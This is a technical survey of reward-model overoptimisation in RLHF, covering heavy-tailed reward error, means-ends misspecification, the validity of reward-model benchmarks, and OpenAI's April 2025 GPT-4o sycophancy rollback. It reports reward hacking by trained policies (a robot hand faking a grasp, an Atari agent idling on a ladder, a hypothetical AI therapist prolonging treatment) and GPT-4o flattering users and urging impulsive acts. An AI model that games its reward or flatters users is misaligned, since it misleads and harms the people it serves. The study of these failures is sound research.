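Using a gold model makes the true reward easy to measure, but it leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their study. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. This kind of failure can't appear in a gold model experiment, because any response the gold model scores highly counts as good.

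The gold model also resembles the learned reward models more than a person does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both came from the GPT-3 family. If the two share mistakes, the gold score will keep rising while the policy exploits them, and the measured decline will come too late or be too small. Eisenstein and colleagues observed something similar when they evaluated their policies with two models. One was a large reward model trained on the same human preferences as the smaller reward models, and the other was a separate language model not trained on those preferences. The separate model's judgements showed more overoptimisation.

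Strong optimisation leads the policy to produce unusual responses, on which the gold model may also be unreliable, so the falling part of a curve is the least certain. Rafailov and colleagues cite a user study that also found overoptimisation, which is evidence that the effect is real. But people might start to prefer earlier versions of the policy at a different KL divergence from the one where the gold score peaks.

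The simulated labels are also cleaner than human labels. Gao and colleagues simulated no disagreement between annotators, and the later studies added only random disagreement. Real annotators can share a bias, such as preferring answers that agree with them, and a larger dataset would teach the reward model this bias more precisely. The benefit of extra data in these experiments is therefore probably an upper estimate of the benefit from extra human labels of the same kind.

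Most of the policies were also small by current standards. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were not capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for policies that are.

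## When a small average error still ruins the policy

In the gold reward model experiments, true reward fell largely because of errors on unusual responses. These errors may barely affect average error and ranking accuracy on ordinary responses. In some constructed cases, the average error can be arbitrarily small, yet optimising the learned reward still leads to a policy no better than the reference, or to the worst possible policy.

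### Heavy-tailed error

A quantity X has a heavy upper tail if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

exp(a·t)·P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

A distribution whose tail isn't heavy is light-tailed. Normal distributions have light tails, while financial returns have heavy ones. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because several are fairly large.

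Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty cannot control a learned reward that has a heavy tail under the reference policy. For any target, however high, some policy has an average learned reward above it and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The construction works as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let q be the probability that the reference policy writes a response with a learned reward above t.
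2. Raise the total probability of those responses from q to p = c/t, multiplying each by the same factor, and scale down all other responses to compensate.
3. The average learned reward rises by at least about c, because a probability of about c/t has moved to responses that score more than t.
4. The KL divergence is p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For large t this is at most about (c/t)·log(1/q).
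5. Let t grow. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero while the gain stays at c or more.

The table shows the cost for c = 10. In every row, the average learned reward rises by about 10 points or more.

| Threshold t | New probability p | KL divergence, heavy tail (q = 1/t³) | KL divergence, light tail (q = exp(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
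| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

A larger KL weight doesn't solve the problem. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty for the policy in the last row is only 0.3 points. The formula for the optimal policy, π0·exp(r̂/β), also gives no valid policy for any β, because its normalizing constant is infinite. Making the reward model more accurate on average doesn't help either, because the tail would still be heavy if every error were a thousand times smaller.

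The extra learned reward brings users almost nothing. In 99.999% of cases, the policy in the last row writes what the reference policy would have written, so if true reward lies between 0 and 10, its average can change by at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when true reward has a light tail, its average under the trained policy approaches its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence between the two goes to zero. They use the term catastrophic Goodhart for high learned reward with no gain in true reward, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target.

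### When the error is light-tailed and independent

Kwa and colleagues also proved an opposite result. Suppose the true reward r* and the error e both have light tails and are independent under the reference policy, and that r* has no upper limit. Then the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

Independence helps because, by the exponential formula, the trained policy is proportional to π0·exp(r*/β)·exp(e/β). If e is independent of r*, the last factor favours neither good nor bad responses, so the policy's true rewards have the same distribution as if training had used r* itself. The error increases the KL divergence but does no other harm. This argument requires tails thin enough for the optimum to exist at every β, and normal distributions meet this condition.

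The contrast between heavy and light tails appears in best-of-N selection as well as under a KL penalty. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whether or Where?*, assuming that the error is independent of true reward and that true reward has an upper limit. With normal error, the selected response's true reward approaches that limit as N grows. With Laplace error, whose tails are exponential, it levels off between the average and the limit. With heavy-tailed error, the selected response eventually becomes no better than a random one.

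A test may end before the decline begins. In one set of simulations, selection under a heavy-tailed error (a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom) was still improving at 512 candidates, so a developer who stopped there would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama responses. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

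Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The highest-scoring sequences were only about 2 points above an ordinary Llama response and were extremely improbable. A policy that wrote the top sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of learned reward at a KL divergence of 13.35.

This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences. It also measured the learned reward, not its error, and a light-tailed learned reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

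In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated tails separately for 500 prompts and found everything from light to heavy. Their finding is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' because the two papers define "heavy-tailed" differently. Hsu, Lei and Chen first rescaled scores to between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to 1. No bounded score can be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

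### How much the theorem matters in practice

Training may never reach the policies in the construction. When the threshold in the table is 10,000, one in a trillion of the reference policy's responses exceeds it. A training run that sampled ten million responses at that rate would have a one in 100,000 chance of producing one above the threshold. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that learned reward and KL divergence would both keep growing during training.

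The rarity of hugely overrated responses protects the policy less if moderately overrated responses resemble them, because the policy can then move towards the extreme in small steps. Kwa and colleagues also expect problems when developers adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. They argue informally, without a proof, that once most of the average score comes from rare extreme responses, making those responses more extreme raises the average more than keeping the others good.

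The theorem does not apply when the reward is limited to a fixed range. If scores lie between 0 and 10, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average score by at most 1 point. AI judges that score on a fixed scale therefore cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart in this strict form. But training on a bounded reward can still go wrong, as in the earlier example with three responses. Clipping the reward to a fixed range can also introduce error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward excluded them.

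Developers could instead change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, analyse Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

log E_π0[(π/π0)^α]/(α − 1).

Raising the probability ratio to a power heavily penalizes turning a very rare response into a less rare one. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 in the first row to 18.4 in the last, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence to a fixed value keeps the gain in learned reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order penalties restrained extreme scores better than KL did. However, a finite gain in learned reward does not guarantee that true reward improves.

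### Error that depends on quality

Real error is probably not independent of quality. Catastrophic Goodhart can still occur, because the construction doesn't assume independence, although the reassuring theorem for light tails does.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light-tailed error still undermines selection for high scores because the error depends on the true reward. True reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 added to their scores, and all others have none. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but a very high score is far more likely to come from a noisy mediocre response than from an excellent one. Kwa and colleagues state that the true reward of the selected responses approaches 0 as the required score rises. The limit is actually 1, because responses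 with true rewards near 1 need the least noise to reach a high score. If the noise were independent of true reward, the true reward of the selected responses would rise without limit.

If the noise in a reward model's scores is largest for the worst responses, selecting the highest-scoring response can do worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues proved this for normally distributed noise and also found it in simulations. One of the reward models that eventually failed ranked 83% of response pairs correctly.

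Current reward models show a similar pattern. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of many mathematics and programming problems. They report detailed statistics for three pairings of a mathematics dataset with a response generator, which gives 18 cases across the six reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16.

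If both kinds of score are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

When a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored answers to school mathematics problems, right answers averaged 4.2 with a variance of 1.9, and wrong answers averaged 1.1 with a variance of 5.3. These figures put the crossover, where the top-scoring wrong answer is expected to overtake the top-scoring right one, at about 280 candidates. This estimate probably overstates the danger, because the wrong answers' scores had their longer tail on the low side, and low-scoring answers are never selected. Across all problems, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates, where it reached 37%. On the subset of problems where selection eventually reduced accuracy, it fell from 16% at 32 candidates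 to 4% at 8,192.

Gui and colleagues examined the highest-scoring responses in public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct more often than the average response. The six exceptions all involved the same programming benchmark, where choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs with a Starling 7B model lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with choosing at random. Starling's scores had looked light-tailed on Llama's chat responses, but that didn't ensure that its highest-scoring programs were correct.

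An average measure was more useful here than the constructed cases suggest. Ranking accuracy over all responses was almost as good as a measure of the top scores at identifying the combinations where a limit on N would help. Only nine of the 130 test splits were positive cases, too few to show which measure is better.

### Treating means as ends

A modest error in the wrong place can do even more damage than the enormous errors that catastrophic Goodhart requires. People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that sees only her choice can't tell whether she likes vegetables or eats them only for her health. If it learns that vegetables are good in themselves, it will serve more of them and never look for a healthy dessert.

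The formal example has three states, and in each period the agent can stay or move. Most of the time it is in a common state, where an attempt to move succeeds with a small probability ε and takes it to an intermediate state. Moving from there takes it to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and M at the goal. The agent's objective is to maximise its average reward per period.

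Let V be the value of a state, meaning the future reward that an ideal agent would collect from there, relative to its long-run average. The step has a high value because the goal comes next. Suppose the learned reward mixes in a little of this value:

r̂ = (1 − w)·r* + w·V.

With M = 20, ε = 1/15 and w = 0.15, the figures are:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
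| Step | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

An agent that always moves spends 88% of its time in the common state and 6% in each of the others. It earns an average true reward of 1.12 and an average learned reward of 1.26. An agent that reaches the step and stays there earns a learned reward of 1.7 per period, so training on r̂ favours it. But its true reward is −1 per period, the lowest average any policy can get.

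The average size of the error, measured on the ideal agent's behaviour, is only 0.17 points on a scale from −1 to 20, and it can be much smaller. With M = 2,000 and ε = 1/1,000, a mixture of w = 0.002 is enough to make staying at the step optimal, and the average error is 0.004. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive w, the optimal policy under r̂ earns −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough (M > 9/w² and ε < w/3 are sufficient).

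Ordinary preference learning can produce this error. Suppose raters compare short clips that start in the same state and end in different ones, and prefer the clip with the more promising ending. Their choices then depend on the difference in value between the two final states. A reward model trained on the assumption that raters judge only the rewards within a clip will fit this difference as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and single-move clips that link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. More data of this kind would only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

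In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable to small reward errors. The agent can't often return to the most rewarding states, and it can return without limit to states that are promising but unrewarding in themselves. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learned its reward function from transcripts of professional sessions. Resisting a compulsion for one minute is a useful early exercise, so the learned function would probably reward it. The therapist could then earn more reward by having a patient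 repeat the exercise indefinitely than by curing them, because a cured patient stops coming.

The result applies most directly to agents and long conversations, where a policy can return to the same situation, and less to a reward model that scores one finished reply. The proof also covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real reward models. A developer would notice a therapist that never made progress and could correct it, but the policy might then settle on another intermediate step. A more general remedy, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is to reward changes in value instead of value itself, so that an agent earns nothing extra for staying at an intermediate step.

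### Wrong assumptions about people

Marklund and colleagues' reward learner fails because it has the wrong model of how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate such a model needs to be. They studied learning from demonstrations, where the learner looks for the reward parameters θ that make a person's observed actions most probable.

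The negative result holds for any dataset and any environment with continuous actions. However small the KL divergence allowed between a person's behavior and the learner's model of it, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters θ is more than half the largest possible. This is true even though every action in the data is that person's most likely one.

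The proof relies on the same property of KL divergence as catastrophic Goodhart. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the assumed model gives a tiny interval around that number a probability of one in a trillion. Suppose also that, if θ is close to 0, the real person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from that interval. The probability is still only 0.1%, and the KL divergence is about 0.02, as in the third row of the first table. The choice is then overwhelming evidence that θ is close to 0, but a learner that uses the assumed model may conclude that θ is close to 1.

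Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the actions that end up in the data. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of θ, for both the person and the model. Roughly, once increasing θ starts to make an action less likely, increasing it further cannot make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in θ is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person and the model, where c measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve. A better model of the person gives a tighter bound on the error in the reward.

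That guarantee can be very loose. When people misjudge how their environment works, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by a constant times the size of the misjudgement. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is 100,000. Concavity can also fail in simple navigation problems.

The experiments were more encouraging: the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed model got closer to the person's behaviour. This held for simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated random slips or were still learning the task, and for ten real people playing a game in which they land a spacecraft. The tests were small, and the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

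A reward model with only small errors can still produce a bad policy, because some environments amplify those errors. For this reason, Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward parameters θ rather than the loss in performance. Marklund and colleagues give an example of such an environment with three states.

A reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses can be small even when its errors would ruin a policy trained on it. The largest errors may be on responses too rare to appear in the sample. Errors of the same average size also do far more harm if they mostly favour bad responses. And if the reward model overrates an intermediate step, the error adds little to the average while the policy only passes through that step, but it determines the outcome once the policy learns to stay there.

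## Do reward-model benchmark scores predict the policies trained on them?

Errors that barely affect a reward model's average accuracy can ruin a policy, yet developers usually choose reward models by accuracy. Training a policy with every candidate would cost too much, so they test the candidates on a benchmark, a fixed set of responses whose correct ranking is known. In the terms of clinical trials, the choice of reward model is the intervention, the quality of the trained policy is the outcome, and the benchmark score is a surrogate endpoint, measured in place of the outcome. If each reward model counts as one trial, the score needs trial-level surrogacy, meaning that reward models with higher scores also produce better policies.

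*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) uses the term "objective mismatch" for the possible gap between a reward model's score and the quality of the policy trained on it. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses those predictions to plan. The most accurate predictor does not always lead to the best plans, because its remaining errors may be in the predictions the plans depend on. In RLHF, developers also judge the final policy with tests that were not used to train the reward model or the policy. The paper notes that reward models often agree with at most 60 to 75% of held-out human choices, so two reward models with the same accuracy can be wrong about very different responses.

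### How a benchmark scores a reward model

Each item in *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark, has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The rejected response is worse for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement. The reward model scores both responses, and the item counts as correct if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the share of correct items, so a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10.

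*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and the final score is the average of the domain scores. In the instruction-following domain, only one of the four responses obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". Another domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score also depends on whether the reward model's gap between right and wrong answers is larger than its gaps among the right answers.

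Under simple assumptions, accuracy would tell a developer how much of a measured gain is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, consider true rewards and errors that are independent and normally distributed. Accuracy on random pairs then determines the reliability ratio λ. They computed the relation numerically, but it also has a closed form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√λ)/π.

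An accuracy of 75% corresponds to λ = 0.5, and 90% to about 0.9. Some reward models in the experiments did not fit this relation. Pairs of reward models with similar accuracy also differed in whether true reward eventually fell, which suggests that the models' errors were not just independent noise.

### Best-of-N selection

Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-N selection fairly well. Malik and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. For each of 113 reward models, they then selected the response to each prompt that the model scored highest. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87.

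Benchmark scoring and best-of-N are very similar tasks, since both require a reward model to put the best of a few responses first. The size of the gaps between rewards doesn't affect which response wins. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. However, the 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the correlation is a weaker guide to choosing between two good ones. Sixteen candidates are also too few to reveal errors on very rare responses.

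Wen and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO directly. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the learned reward by the gain from optimising the gold reward itself. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. The 90 pairs reuse the same ten policies, so they provide less information than 90 separate trials would.

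Accuracy predicted best-of-N results best when the test items compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, comparisons between top and middling responses were more useful, probably because PPO moves the policy further and its later progress depends on telling good responses apart. Testing with responses from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve the predictions.

### Reinforcement learning

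When developers train a policy, benchmark scores are more useful for identifying bad reward models than for ranking good ones. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 points on nine tests, and a comparable model trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO model.

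Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. Malik and colleagues had built these reward models from a different base model than the policy, or trained them on different prompts from those in the PPO run. Switching to another benchmark would not have helped, because the five sets of benchmark scores they compared correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98 across the 17 reward models.

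An AI judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. For example, it might prefer a sympathetic reply because the reply has bullet points, and a policy trained on that judge could learn to add bullet points and leave out the sympathy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two judges whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. The collapsed policy's judge, RRM-32B, gave unsound reasons more often. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for the other judge.

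Lai and colleagues report that judges' accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the policies trained on them. A stricter score, which also requires the judge to give a sound reason, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The figures for the other six judges whose policies they list give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons still looks useful, but six judges are too few to establish how much it adds. Another limitation is that a single Gemini model both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them.

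A broader comparison found that accuracy predicted policy improvement less well. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and measured true reward with a separate gold model. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, which accuracy measures directly, but these 13 probably differed in many other ways that accuracy does not capture.

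Good results in best-of-N do not guarantee good results in training either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three reward models that performed similarly in best-of-N, two of which quickly made the policy worse under PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on a chat test. It also found that responses tended to get longer when training used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Contrary to the usual pattern, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, had a slightly higher rank correlation with results for PPO (0.37) than for best-of-N (0.26), though both were low.

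Most of these experiments measured the outcome with another model or an automated test. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They chose nine highly rated reward models, used each to label responses to 8,000 prompts, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, and four of the nine reward models brought no measurable benefit.

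RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings, while Frick and colleagues' own benchmark had a correlation of 0.77. Sampling error in the votes accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in ratings, so it weakens the correlations only slightly. The small number of reward models is a bigger problem. With nine of them, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it doesn't account for the many metrics the researchers compared. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

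### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even without exploitable errors, a reward model can be a poor guide for training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of a policy-gradient step also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance,

Var_π[r̂(x, y)],

which equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. Only responses that the current policy is likely to write make much difference. If their scores are nearly equal, the gradient is close to zero.

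Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, including a garbled one and an excellent one, and two reward models score each response from 0 to 1. A competent policy almost never writes the garbled response, and a weak policy almost never writes the excellent one.

| Response | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B | Competent policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | about 0% | 50% |
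| Adequate | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Excellent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | about 0% |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while B ranks two of the three correctly. For the competent policy, the only gap that matters is between adequate and excellent, which is 0.02 under A and 1 under B. Let p be the probability of the excellent response, g this gap and η the learning rate. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response and there is no KL penalty, then

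dp/dt = 2·η·g·p²·(1 − p)².

The time to reach any target is therefore inversely proportional to g. At η = 0.1, raising p from 50% to 90% takes about 66 steps with B and 3,300 with A, even though A is the more accurate reward model.

A is the better choice for the weak policy. It scores adequate responses 0.98 higher than garbled ones, so after about 68 steps the policy writes adequate responses 90% of the time. B scores garbled responses slightly higher than adequate ones, so training on it slowly makes the policy worse. B's high score for excellent responses hardly matters as long as the policy almost never writes one.

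Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the expected reward, true or learned, by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. In the example, the competent policy's reward variance is 2,500 times smaller under A, so the bound is about 14 times as large, and the actual time is 50 times as long. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for policies like the one in the example, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, as long as the inaccurate model scores a single very good response far above the rest.

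To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with six reward models, all rescaled to the same range. Five had learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The sixth kept the gold model's ranking of responses but had smaller gaps between their scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
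|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model raised gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

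The negative correlations depend partly on the sixth reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five in the same order, so we can't tell from these five which of the two matters. Accuracy on other models' responses, which most benchmarks measure, ranks the five in nearly the opposite order, which shows the risk of testing on those responses.

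High variance speeds up training but does not ensure that training raises gold reward. In the first two passes, training on one learned reward raised gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, gold reward levels off sooner under a learned reward and may fall. Razin and colleagues also trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the language model. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in learned reward, but its inaccuracy limited the gain in gold reward.

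A developer can rescale a flat reward to widen the gaps between its scores. GRPO does this automatically when it standardises the scores within a group of responses. In the example, this would make A's gap of 0.02 as useful as B's gap of 1, but it would also magnify noise. If A's scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, only 4% of their variance for the competent policy would reflect quality. A group with identical scores gives no signal, as *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) points out.

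The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem. When an AI judge scored responses one at a time, the scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. Having the judge compare each response with a fixed reference answer on a five-level scale worked better, even though the developers trained with GRPO. They also tried a reward based on the judge's raw preference scores, but it gave nearly the maximum reward for negligible differences, and large gaps help only if they correspond to real differences in quality.

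### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, but some wrong rewards can speed up training. In the example's simple policy, each response's adjustable score grows in proportion to π(y)·(r̂(y) − V), which is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward V. Suppose an excellent response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The mediocre response's score then grows about 26 times as fast as the excellent one's. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall at the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time, and that wrongly giving it a low reward can avoid the delay.

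They saw a related effect when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both. There were exceptions, and half credit worked well when the two instructions were about equally easy.

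These results led Shang and colleagues to modify the accuracy measure so that it ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training usually makes such responses less likely. The modified measure generally predicted gains in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains also stayed below 0.4.

They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses hardly affect training. But rare, overrated responses are still a danger, because the probability below which a response is rare enough shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

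### What a trial-level validation would need

The evidence supports using a benchmark to discard clearly poor reward models, and to choose one for best-of-N selection when the number of candidates is moderate and the prompts are similar to the benchmark's. It does not support choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning because it tops a leaderboard. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

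Validating a benchmark properly would require training policies with many reward models of the kind developers choose between. If the true correlation were 0.6, a study of nine reward models would typically give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, and a study of 50 would give one from about 0.4 to 0.75. Including reward models trained on deliberately corrupted labels widens the range of quality and can make a benchmark look more useful than it is for choosing among good candidates.

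The study would also need several starting policies, training algorithms and levels of optimisation. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the result of judging a reward model by the policy it produces depends on all these choices. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference between policies is due to chance. Researchers should fix the stopping point in advance, because reporting the best checkpoint of each run, as Malik and colleagues did, can hide a later decline.

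People should judge the final policies without knowing which reward model trained them. Because the reward model also learned to predict human approval, a flaw that misleads raters can affect both the reward model and the judgments of the final policies. Checks of factual accuracy or completed tasks would catch some of these errors. The researchers would then need to choose a benchmark metric on one set of reward models and test it on another. A prediction interval for the difference between two policies would be more useful than a correlation, because a developer usually chooses between reward models whose scores are only a few points apart.

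## GPT-4o in April 2025: adding a reward based on user ratings

Relying on users' approval probably distorted both the training and the final testing of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then tested it on a small number of users, who liked it. Within days of the launch, OpenAI withdrew the update because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have.

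### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

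OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change was an additional reward signal based on user ratings. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

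The two accounts establish that OpenAI added this reward, that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and that no test required for release measured sycophancy, but not that the ratings caused the change. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change in the update may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI does not report training the same update without the ratings, which would have tested their effect directly.

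### Why the tests did not stop it

| Check before release | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update | Flattery can improve ratings and usage |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | No score to set against the other results |
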